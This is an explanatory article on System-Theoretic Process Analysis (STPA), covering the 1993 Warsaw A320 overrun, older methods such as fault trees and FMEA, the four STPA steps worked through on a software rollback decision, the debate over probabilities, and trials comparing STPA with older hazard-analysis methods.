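# STPA hazard analysis: its record in aviation, cars and at Google, and its use on AI systems

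## Why systems can cause harm when nothing breaks

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, to work out in advance how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with her colleagues in the 2000s from a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods mostly search for parts that could fail. STPA covers those failures and also accidents in which the machines, software and people all do what is required of them but together still cause harm. Aircraft makers, carmakers and Google have tried it, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence.

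### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain while a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction, so the crew followed their airline's manual and flew about 20 knots faster than normal as a safety margin. The tower's wind data lagged behind the weather, so the tower told the crew to expect a light wind from ahead and to the side. The plane touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

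These figures and the timings below come from the official inquiry's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994). The pilot had banked to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right main wheels touched down first, 770 metres past the threshold of the 2,800-metre runway. The left main wheels came down firmly nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Between the two touchdowns, the pilots tried the wheel brakes and pulled the reverser levers all the way back, with no effect.

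An A320 slows down using thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards, ground spoilers, which rise from the wings to destroy lift, and wheel brakes. The aircraft's software released the reversers only when a load of at least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear. It released the spoilers under the same condition or when the main wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override the software in either case. (Some later accounts combine the two conditions. Thomas's 2018 slides, *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, list both as requirements for a landing.) The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left wheels settled. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, and 51 people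 were seriously injured.

The lock was itself a safety measure. Reversers that open in flight endanger the aircraft, and the designers wanted to stop a pilot from selecting them too early, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their STPA handbook. The designers had not allowed for a fast landing on a wet runway with one wing low. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots, the aircraft's speed when the nosewheel came down, lift held up 49.5 of its roughly 59 tonnes. That left about 9 tonnes on the wheels, but the software required 6.3 on each side, or 12.6 in all. Even a perfectly level landing would have meant a wait of about four seconds. The spoilers, which are meant to remove that lift, stayed shut until enough of it had gone without them. The alternative condition did not help because the tyres skated on the standing water and never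 spun up to speed.

The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, but the tread on three of the four main tyres was considerably worn, so it is slightly debatable whether every part worked. It named the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did. Leyman's estimates suggest that any one of three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. Without the delay in braking, and with everything else as it was, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres. With speed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual it would have needed 2,225 metres, and without the skating about 2,350. Changing the logic to remove the delay would have left less than 100 metres of runway, and Leyman had to guess some of the model's inputs. According to Thomas, Airbus later lowered the load that the software required from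 6.3 tons to 2.

### What a search for failures finds

Engineers had established ways of looking for hazards long before 1993, and they still use them. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an unwanted event, such as "no braking after touchdown", and works backwards. The analyst asks what could directly cause that event, joins the answers with AND and OR, and repeats the question for each answer until every branch ends in a basic event, such as a broken switch. The analyst then combines the probabilities of the basic events to calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

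Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail (a switch might stick open or closed) and traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system.

In functional hazard assessment (FHA), a standard early step in aircraft design, engineers examine the aircraft's functions instead of its parts. For reverse thrust, they would list losing it on landing and having it activate in flight, and rate how severe each would be. The worse the rating, the less likely that outcome must be in the finished design.

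If a careful team had applied all of these methods to the A320's brakes, their FMEA would have listed a shock-absorber switch that sticks, and their fault tree would have included a failed computer and a hydraulic leak. But at Warsaw the switches reported the load correctly and the computer followed its rule. Thomas describes how engineers typically check such a design. They duplicate the sensors and computers, inject single faults, and verify that the reversers stay shut until several sensors agree. That last check confirms the behaviour that caused the harm at Warsaw. A design can pass all of these checks, and the aircraft can still run off the end of the runway as it did there.

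This is only a tendency of the methods. An analyst who had already thought of that landing could have written "aircraft down, but too little load on one side" into a fault tree. Leveson (2011) herself, in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls fault trees inadequate "if they focus on component failure", which leaves room for fault trees that don't. FHA comes closer to covering such cases, since "no reverse thrust on landing" belongs on its list whatever the reason. But the list doesn't help the analyst find how a design could lead to that outcome with every part working.

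Leveson and Thomas trace a deeper difficulty to the habit of analysing a system's parts separately and adding up the results. This works when each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system, and when no feedback loops connect the parts. The spoilers and the lift at Warsaw formed such a loop, because the spoilers needed weight on the wheels before they could deploy, and deploying them would have put weight on the wheels. Failure probabilities are also hard to assign to design rules. Engineers can measure the rate at which a switch wears out, but the A320's rule would have kept the reversers locked every time the same landing was repeated. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) criticises fault trees containing boxes labelled "Software Fails", since a program that does what its programmers intended has not failed in any sense that such a box can capture.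 *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses milder wording, describing the older tools' assumptions about causes as "no longer complete".

### Reliability and safety

People easily confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a thing will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can determine a valve's reliability by testing it on a bench, but Leveson argues that a statement about its safety means nothing until one knows what plant it sits in and what flows through it. In this sense, safety is an emergent property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact.

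A system can therefore be reliable and unsafe. Leveson retells a case from an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. As programmed, the computer sounded the alarm and kept the cooling water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, and more reliable components would not have prevented this.

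Unreliable behavior can also be safe, as when operators prevent an accident by departing from a written procedure. And sometimes making a system more reliable makes it less safe. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher by then.

Leveson uses "failure" in the engineer's narrow sense, for a part that does not meet its requirements, and classes a wrong requirement as a design error. The reactor program and the A320's braking rule could also be called failures of design, so the disagreement is partly about the word. But the distinction matters in practice, because redundancy and sturdier parts are remedies for failures in her sense and do nothing for a bad rule, which a second computer will follow just as the first does.

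### Accidents as a loss of control

STAMP is Leveson's attempt at a theory of accidents that covers both kinds. In her 2004 paper, and at greater length in her book, she treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the constraints that keep a system's behavior safe are not adequately enforced. In the chemical plant, the constraint was that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor, and nobody had written it into the program. At Warsaw, the reversers had to stay closed in flight and open promptly on the runway. The designers had enforced the first constraint so strictly that the second was not met in unusual conditions.

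A thermostat illustrates the basic terms. The thermostat is the *controller*, and the heated room is the *controlled process*. Switching the heater on or off is a *control action*, and the temperature reading the thermostat receives is *feedback*. The thermostat also stores the room's current temperature, the target temperature and a rule for responding to the difference. Together these form its *process model*, the controller's representation of what it controls. The equivalent in a person is a mental model.

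Leveson, drawing on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, says that any controller needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. A flaw in any of these can cause an accident even when every device works. For example, a working thermostat placed in sunlight will leave the heater off in a cold room.

Many accidents of the Warsaw type happen because a controller's process model does not match reality. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge with the loss of 193 lives, assumed that the crew had shut the bow doors. He could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. At Warsaw, both the software and the pilots had the wrong model. The software treated the aircraft as not yet landed, while the pilots, as the Main Commission inferred from their actions, took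 the bump of the right wheels to mean that both sides were down. Only the right wheels were down, and for nine seconds the crew gave commands for an aircraft fully on the ground while the software applied the rules for one still in the air.

### The same loop for managers and regulators

Ashby's conditions allow the controller to be a person. Leveson gives the example of an oil refinery's manager, who needs a model of how well trained the staff are and how well they maintain the safety equipment. The oil company's chief executive needs a less detailed model that covers many refineries. Leveson draws the whole system as a hierarchy that runs from the legislature through regulators and company management to the operator and the equipment, with commands passing down and feedback passing up.

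| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heated room | Heater on or off | Temperature reading | Actual and desired temperature |
| A320 braking software | Aircraft after touchdown | Release or lock reversers and spoilers | Shock-absorber switches, wheel speed | In the air, or on the ground |
| Refinery manager | Refinery and its staff | Work instructions, resources | Audits, incident reports | State of equipment and training |
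| Aviation regulator | Airlines and manufacturers | Regulations, certificates | Accident and maintenance reports | How safely the industry operates |

The approach is *sociotechnical* because the analyst puts people, organisations and rules in the same diagram as the hardware. A diagram of the Warsaw accident would therefore include more than the crew and the aircraft. Lufthansa controlled its crews partly through a manual, which allowed 20 extra knots in windshear where Airbus's manual allowed 15, and gave no method for working out how much more runway the extra speed would require. The weather service gave the tower old wind readings. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first, but it addressed its recommendations to the airline, Airbus and the Polish aviation authorities, so in practice it also looked beyond the cockpit.

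The diagram also covers accidents in which parts fail. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas release in December 1984 killed at least 2,000 people, gauges and protective equipment were out of order, and both the government and the company blamed a worker who had been washing out pipes. Leveson looks at the managers, who had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cold in order to save money. They then raised the temperature alarm from 11 °C to 20 °C to suit the warmer tanks, and stopped keeping a log of tank temperatures. In the control loop, this removed a control and then the feedback that would have shown it was missing.

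The thermostat analogy fits less well at higher levels of control. People have their own purposes and adapt to rules, and analysts can't inspect a regulator's process model as they could a thermostat's circuit. Delays are also longer, since a standard can take years to write and the technology may have changed by then. Leveson acknowledges both points, and adds that control in her sense need not mean rigid orders, since a company can also set objectives and leave the details to people at lower levels. Readers of any STAMP analysis of an organisation can fairly ask how precise it is at the upper levels.

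### Looking back and looking ahead

Investigators apply the theory after an accident using CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), and engineers apply it before one using STPA. Google has adopted both methods. Investigators using CAST on the Warsaw overrun would start from the known loss and ask of each controller, from the braking software up to the people who wrote the manual, why its actions made sense given the information it had.

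The early support for STAMP all came from analyses of past accidents. In 2004 Leveson reported that she and her colleagues had applied the model to several accidents, including a lost satellite and a contaminated water supply, and had found more causal factors than the official investigators cited. She called this evaluation informal. It was also an easy test in one respect, because the analysts already knew the outcome in each case.

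Engineers using STPA work without that knowledge. On the A320, they would have had only a design on paper, and would have had to ask when it would be dangerous for the software to keep the reversers locked. STPA turns that question into a four-step procedure.

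## The four steps of STPA, worked through on one decision

Leveson and Thomas set out the procedure in their 2018 handbook. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and builds loss scenarios to explain how those actions could occur. SAE International, an engineering standards body, kept these four steps in the first standard for STPA, published in March 2025. People from more than 47 companies helped write it, according to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025).

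STPA needs only pencil and paper, and one small decision is enough to show the whole method. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, taught it that way at SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. In their example, a service has begun to return errors, possibly because of a new version released shortly before. The on-call engineer has to decide whether to roll the service back to its previous version. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, used the same example at an MIT workshop and wrote out more of the intermediate results.

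### Step 1: losses and hazards

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They choose the losses before the analysis starts, and a loss need not involve injury. For the online service, Thomas and colleagues list loss of revenue (L-1), loss of trust in the brand (L-2), loss of legal compliance (L-3), and injury or death (L-4).

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. The definition separates what designers can control from what they can't. The engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A hazard does not always end in a loss. For example, a service might return errors while nobody is using it. Klein and colleagues note that hazards give engineers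 time to act.

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H-1: The service is unreachable | L-1, L-2 |
| H-2: The service delivers outdated or inaccurate data | L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| H-3: The service cannot respond within the desired time | L-1, L-2 |
| H-4: The service delivers data to unauthorised parties | L-2, L-3 |

Each entry lists the system, the condition to avoid, and the losses that could follow. Inverting the condition gives a *safety constraint*, which the system must satisfy to avoid the hazard. H-1 becomes "the service must be reachable". Thomas and colleagues add a second constraint for when the first one fails: if the service is unreachable, incident responders must be notified. Neither constraint specifies a remedy, because choosing one this early could cause analysts to overlook a better one.

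Beginners often list causes instead of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against entries such as "brake failure" and "operator is distracted", and for the online service "the monitoring system crashes" would be the same mistake. An analyst who starts from a few known causes of a hazard can easily miss the others. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in it, since the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

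### Step 2: the control structure

The *control structure* is a diagram that joins control loops like the thermostat's into one hierarchy, with the highest authority at the top. The simplest version of the rollback example has a single loop:

- **Controller:** the on-call engineer
- **Controlled process:** the online service
- **Control action:** roll back to the previous version
- **Feedback:** errors in the service's responses, the timeline of recent releases, and complaints that customers have escalated
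- **Mental model:** whether the service is returning errors, and whether they are linked to the new version
- **Decision rule:** if there are errors and they are linked to the new version, roll back

Analysts can work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. In the handbook's main example, a computer has to pulse an aircraft's brakes during a skid, so it needs feedback that indicates skidding, such as wheel speeds. Similarly, an engineer who has to decide whether a new version is to blame needs to know when it went live. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as a controller that receives no feedback about what it controls.

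Software engineers are more used to drawing data flow diagrams, in which requests pass from a user through servers to a database. That diagram would leave out the on-call engineer, whose decision is the subject of the analysis. In a control structure, the users' requests and the service's responses are only side arrows. Leveson and Thomas also want each arrow labeled with the meaning of a message, such as "wheel speed", rather than its medium, such as "shared bus".

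Commands and feedback can be hard to tell apart because both can provoke a reaction. A pilot who declares an emergency prompts a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it, so the declaration counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two usually does little harm. If the analyst doesn't ask in step 3 what happens when the message is missing, the same question comes up in step 4. A command arrow doesn't imply that the command will arrive or that anyone will obey it.

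### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. A rollback has one because engineers usually change versions in stages, perhaps 1% of the service first, then 10%, then all of it.

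| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer does not roll back when the current version is harming users | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| Given | The engineer rolls back when the previous version has a security issue | H-4 |
| Mistimed | The engineer rolls back too late after the current version starts to return errors | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| Wrong duration | The engineer stops the rollback too soon, before it has removed the faulty version everywhere | H-1, H-2, H-3 |

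The entries follow a template that gives who acts, the type, the command, the context and the hazards that could result. Thomas and colleagues give no hazards for the last two rows, but a faulty version that stays in use would lead to the same hazards as in the first row. Readers can use the codes to trace any entry back to a loss. For example, the second row leads to H-4, data reaching unauthorised parties, and from there to lost trust and a breach of the law.

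Tracing can also show that the first step missed a hazard. Thomas and colleagues considered an engineer who rolls back when the current version is doing no harm. None of their four hazards covered this, so they proposed a fifth, that the service cannot maintain its release schedule. Leveson and Thomas expect this kind of revision and do not require analysts to finish one step before starting the next.

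The context is the part people most often get wrong. Klein and colleagues ask their audience whether "use butter knife" is safe, and nobody can answer without knowing what the knife is for. "The engineer rolls back" has the same problem. If a command were unsafe in every context, the designers would leave it out. The context should be the true state of the system. Some analysts instead write the result, as in "provides the brake command resulting in a collision". Others write what the controller believes, but mistaken beliefs are causes and belong in step 4.

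Analysts list an unsafe control action even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail when it is needed. They invert the action, as they did the hazards, to get a constraint on the controller. In this case, the engineer must roll back within a set time when the current version is harming users.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible as a way of sorting commands, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. (A command of the wrong size or direction, such as too little braking, falls under the second type.) But the analysts may still not think of every context. Thomas and colleagues include a rollback to a version that no longer fits the way the database is organised. A team that didn't know the database had changed could fill in all four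 rows and miss it. Klein and colleagues promise a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss. Leveson is more cautious in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), which says that no one can ensure completeness in a process that isn't mathematical.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe control action could occur, or why a safe command would not take effect. The 2018 handbook gives long lists of possible causes, arranged around the control loop. Thomas later made the step stricter by defining four classes of scenario. He says in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) that he wanted to help newcomers who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps. His earlier slides, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023), give another aim, which is to make the result depend less on who does the analysis.

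The scenarios for "the engineer does not roll back when the current version is harming users" begin with a *flawed decision*, in which the engineer receives correct feedback but still does not act. In one of Klein and colleagues' scenarios, the developers and the reliability engineers share on-call duty, and each group expects the other to handle the alert. In another, a new traffic pattern triggers a hidden bug, and the engineer blames the traffic. The engineer might also doubt that the rollback will work, or belong to an organisation that values fast releases over ending an incident quickly.

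With *flawed feedback*, the service is harming users but the engineer's information does not show it. Perhaps nobody set up an alert for this type of error, or the alert goes to the wrong group. Thomas and colleagues describe monitoring that sends artificial requests to the service and checks the replies. If the fault affects only kinds of requests that the monitoring never sends, every check will pass.

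In the other two classes the engineer does order the rollback, so the unsafe control action has not occurred, but the hazard still follows. When the *command is not delivered*, something stops it on the way to the service. The release system might queue it behind routine releases because it has no way to mark an emergency. A freeze on all changes to the live service would also block it.

When the *process does not respond*, the service receives the rollback command but stays on the faulty version. Suppose the new version no longer needs a supporting service, and a colleague shuts that service down. A bug then turns up in the new version and the engineer tries to roll back, but the old version cannot start without the supporting service. Removing an unused service is routine, and a list of component failures would be unlikely to include it. In another scenario, the live service contains an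 emergency fix that someone made by hand. An automatic check finds that the service does not match its records and blocks the rollback to avoid overwriting the fix.

The classes overlap. Klein and colleagues treat an engineer's lack of permission to roll back as a command not delivered, while the workshop version puts missing permissions under a process that does not respond. The choice of class matters little as long as the problem appears somewhere. Leveson and Thomas are more worried about analysts who list causes such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power" without explaining how they lead to a hazard. Such a list covers one fault at a time, as an FMEA does, and can miss how several factors combine.

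### How the questions multiply

Pairing each of the four types of unsafe control action with each of the four classes of scenario gives 16 questions per control action, so a system with 25 control actions would have 400 questions. If each type of unsafe control action had three contexts, there would be 1,200. These figures are only illustrative, because some types do not apply to some control actions, and one question may lead to several scenarios or none.

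Real analyses grow to this size. In *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis*, Kim reports a study of a subsea gas compression system that produced 130 unsafe control actions and 976 loss scenarios, about seven and a half per action. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) gives a figure of up to a few thousand requirements for a helicopter operation or a network of autonomous vehicles.

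For this reason, analysts keep the diagram abstract for as long as they can. Leveson and Thomas draw two or three pilots as one "flight crew", and begin with "climb" before listing the separate levers and switches. Thomas and colleagues also have a more detailed diagram of the rollback example, in which a program called the rollout manager sits between the engineer and the service. This diagram shows at least seven commands, which would raise the number of questions from 16 to 112. Analysts can add such detail where they need it, for example to work out why a command never arrives. Early in a project, which Leveson and Thomas consider the most efficient time to begin, there may be no detail to add.

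### From scenarios to design changes and tests

Engineers use the scenarios to write more specific constraints, change the design and plan tests. In the scenario where a colleague shut down a supporting service, a constraint might be that every service the previous version needs must stay available as long as engineers may have to roll back to that version. The tool for shutting down services could enforce this by first checking whether that version needs the service. To test this, engineers could remove a dependency in a trial system and then attempt a rollback. In the scenario where the rollback is stuck in a queue, the release system could give emergency commands priority, and engineers could test this by filling the queue and sending an emergency command.

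Leveson and Thomas describe how this worked in an aircraft factory, where Nathaniel Peper, then a master's student at MIT, led a study of large powered vehicles that carried parts and relied on scanners to avoid hitting people. The team found that a worker under schedule pressure could switch off a troublesome scanner and leave the next driver unaware that it was off. They proposed warning lights or a tone whenever the scanners were off, and motors that stopped when they met resistance.

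Some scenarios have no good design solution, so designers pass them to the people who run the system, as procedures or as assumptions to monitor. Years later, an engineer who wants to remove an inconvenient check can trace it back to the scenario it was meant to prevent, and to the hazards and losses that scenario could lead to.

### The dispute over probabilities

None of these steps produces a probability, which aircraft engineers are used to having. A typical requirement, quoted and criticised by Leveson and Thomas, is that all wheel braking be lost during landing or an abandoned take-off in fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. STPA would identify the ways braking could be lost, but would not estimate how often each will happen.

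Leveson's first argument for leaving the numbers out is that engineers have nothing to base them on. At the start of a project, when engineers decide where to spend their effort, they have no detailed design to calculate from. Records of past failures apply to old systems, and people usually build a new one because they want something different. Software does not wear out at a measurable rate. People are also poor at guessing, and Leveson cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky which suggests that people judge an event to be unlikely if no cause comes easily to mind. In one example from the handbook, a manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

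Leveson also draws on projects in which she and her colleagues compared STPA with official risk assessments. One, for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The assessment relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development, neither of which helps if the requirements are wrong. She reports that STPA found realistic and relatively likely scenarios for every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable. In another project, the operators of a new naval vessel ignored the STPA results, and within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine.

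This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Leveson herself calls it anecdotal and says only that the collision "sounds like" a scenario the analysis had identified. Calling a scenario relatively likely is also itself an estimate of likelihood. Her examples show that official estimates can leave out important causes, which is a good reason to look for causes first, but they don't rule out making a useful estimate afterwards.

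Critics object that nobody can rank the risks without probabilities. A team with 976 scenarios and a limited budget has to choose which to address, and severity alone doesn't distinguish a disaster expected every year from one expected every million years. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) found in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems* that STAMP and STPA may reduce the potential for surprises by improving people's understanding of a system, but that decisions about risk also need other approaches.

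Leveson's reply is to rank by severity and by the strength of the controls available. Severity comes from the tracing, since every scenario leads back to a loss whose importance the stakeholders have already decided. For the strength of controls, she suggests four levels:

1. The designers can eliminate the cause.
2. The design can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
3. The design or the operators can detect the cause and limit its effects.
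4. Only training and procedures are available.

In the rollback example, a check in the shutdown tool could put the missing supporting service at the first or second level. An engineer's reluctance to roll back might be at the fourth, where the remaining risk is greatest. Leveson used a more elaborate version of this idea for NASA to compare hundreds of possible designs for crewed space exploration, which had no accident history.

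The reply works best in cases like that one. The scale measures how well engineers can deal with a cause, and Leveson acknowledges she is assuming that this affects how likely the hazard is. Two causes at the same level could differ a thousandfold in how often they occur. Her argument is also weaker for an online service than for a new spacecraft, because the service's operators may release new versions every week and can count how many cause trouble and how long each rollback takes. They have little reason to ignore those numbers, even though the numbers don't cover kinds of failure that have never happened.

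Users of STPA have begun to add their own rankings. Google's engineers, for example, plot possible fixes by effort and impact. Kim's study scored its results on three new criteria and set aside 38 of the 130 unsafe control actions and 258 of the 976 scenarios as significantly less critical. The SAE standard has an appendix on STPA and risk estimation. But no ranking method has become standard, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) lists how to rank unsafe control actions objectively as an open research question.

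## Trials of STPA against older methods, from 2012

In an early guide, the *STPA Primer*, the developers of STPA called the causes it identifies a "superset" of those that other techniques find. Leveson and Thomas add in the *STPA Handbook* that it took much less time and money. Since about 2012, researchers have tested such claims by applying STPA and an older method to the same system and comparing the results.

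In the early comparisons, analysts using STPA may have benefited from hindsight. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists one comparison from Beihang University in China. FTA and FMEA had failed to prevent the causes of 20 serious events that threatened flight safety, and STPA identified the gaps. The report mentions no attempt to hide those events from the analysts. In 2014, researchers from MIT and Honeywell compared STPA with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes and found the standard process weak on software and human behaviour. Analysts who can read the older analysis before applying STPA have an advantage similar to hindsight.

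### A flaw hidden from the analysts

Thomas (2020) points out in *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA* that after an incident, the users of any method can find a place in their old analysis to add the flaw. He argues that the real test is whether they find it beforehand. He describes a trial in which separate teams analyzed an industrial cooling system without knowing about a flaw in its design.

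The system pumped coolant past a process that generated heat. A digital controller shut the process down if the coolant's pressure or flow fell too low or its temperature rose too high. Each measurement had only one sensor, so a single faulty sensor could force a needless shutdown, which cost about $1 million. An upgrade to three sensors per measurement would cost about the same. The new controller would treat any sensor whose signal went outside its calibrated range as broken and ignore it. If all three sensors for one measurement went out of range, it would shut the process down. According to the fault tree, the upgrade would reduce needless shutdowns from about one every 38 years to one every 757 years.

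The flaw was in the range of the flow sensors. The designers had used years of flow records to set the upper limit at 60 gallons a minute. But every nine months the maintenance plan called for running both pumps at once, each big enough to supply the whole system alone. This pushed the flow above 60 and put all three sensors out of range. The controller treated them as broken and shut down the process, which had more coolant than it needed. The owners could expect a $1 million shutdown about every nine months, even with every part working as designed.

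One of the older methods in the trial was the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "higher" and "lower" to each physical quantity.

| Method | Analysts | Person-hours | Found the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Seven teams of newcomers, trained by an STPA expert | 1 to 32 | Yes, all seven |
| HAZOP | Professional HAZOP practitioners | 120 | No |
| FMEA | Professionals with FMEA experience | More than 1,000 | No |
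| FTA | Specialists with decades of experience | Not available | No |

The HAZOP team came very close. In Thomas's simplified excerpt, they considered a higher flow and named its cause, both pumps running at once, but recorded that it would have no meaningful effect because a high flow of coolant is good. The FMEA team considered a flow sensor that reads too high, but relied on the other two sensors to compensate. The STPA teams could start from the needless shutdown and ask what would make the controller command it. One possible cause is that the controller wrongly treats all three flow sensors as broken. Asking how that could happen leads to the 60-gallon limit and the two pumps.

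The published accounts of the trial differ in some details. Thomas and Van Houdt describe every team as expert practitioners and the later incidents as catastrophic. Thomas's slides describe the STPA teams as beginners, some of them students with no professional experience, and the loss as financial. If the STPA teams were beginners, the result is more impressive. The slides also give seven STPA teams in one place and ten repetitions of the study in another. Some teams had a facilitator who was only "partially blind" to the flaw and could have unintentionally steered them towards it.

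The choice of system also favoured STPA. A trial like this needs a design with a flaw that ordinary safety work failed to catch, so the older methods had already missed it once. A fair series of trials would also include flaws that an FMEA or a fault tree had caught. Thomas calls the comparison a single data point, and notes that the FMEA team considered many more details of the design than the others. The trial is good evidence that STPA's questions lead people to this kind of flaw, but it doesn't show how common such flaws are or what the STPA teams would have missed elsewhere in the plant.

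This trial is easy to confuse with one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, but the two appear to be separate. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, lists EPRI's work as a blind study of whether several methods could identify an accident. EPRI studied high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a nuclear reactor in an emergency, whereas one of Thomas's slides refers to "stator cooling", which keeps the fixed windings of an electrical generator from overheating.

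### Drones with more than one controller

In 2017 Johnson, a researcher at MIT and in the US Air Force, compared STPA with functional hazard assessment (FHA) on an unmanned aircraft with automation that detects and avoids other aircraft. Separate teams of experts applied the two methods. Johnson was interested in coordination between controllers that act on the same thing. For example, when a pilot on the ground and the automation on board both try to avoid another aircraft, one might steer left while the other steers right.

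Johnson sorted the ways coordination can become unsafe into nine categories. Thomas and Van Houdt report that FHA did not cover five of them, which contained about 45% of known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. Together, these figures suggest that FHA caught about a quarter of the scenarios. Johnson also compared the safety requirements from each analysis and found that experts using standard techniques had missed critical ones.

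The gap is large, but Johnson chose a question that suited STPA. His study, *Extending Systems-Theoretic Safety Analyses for Coordination*, was intended to improve how STPA handles this problem, coordination between controllers. FHA examines failed functions and has no step for checking whether two working controllers will interfere with each other. Engineers also follow FHA with fault trees and other analyses, which might have found some of the missing scenarios. Most, and perhaps all, of the "known" scenarios were ones that STPA had found, so STPA could hardly score badly. Johnson's result is better evidence for adding an analysis of coordination to FHA than for a general ranking of the two methods.

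### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports the most carefully designed of these comparisons, run at the University of Stuttgart. The researchers randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used FTA, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The pairings rotated between groups, so every method was applied to every system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know what the experiment was testing. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

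| Average result | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both FTA (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021) but took longer, and these differences were all statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA, but not significantly more than FTA.

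The three shares in the first row of results add up to 100%, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner seem to have added the lists together without merging requirements that appeared on more than one. If all three methods had led to identical lists, each would have scored a third. The groups using STPA wrote longer lists, but that doesn't show whether they found anything the other groups missed, which is what the developers' "superset" claim is about.

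The groups also took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA, so although they listed about 36% more requirements, they listed only about 10% more per hour. They used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes allowed for STPA, and might have continued without the limit. The second row has a different problem, because the scheme for sorting requirements into types came partly from Leveson's own book. Each group handed in one list per session, so the statistics on effectiveness depend on nine lists, three for each method, rather than on 21 people.

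Neither Abdulkhaleq nor Wagner invented STPA, so their study is more independent than Thomas's or Johnson's. However, one of the three people who tested the experiment in advance was developing software for STPA, so they weren't complete outsiders. They acknowledged that students may not represent professionals, and planned to repeat the study with industry experts.

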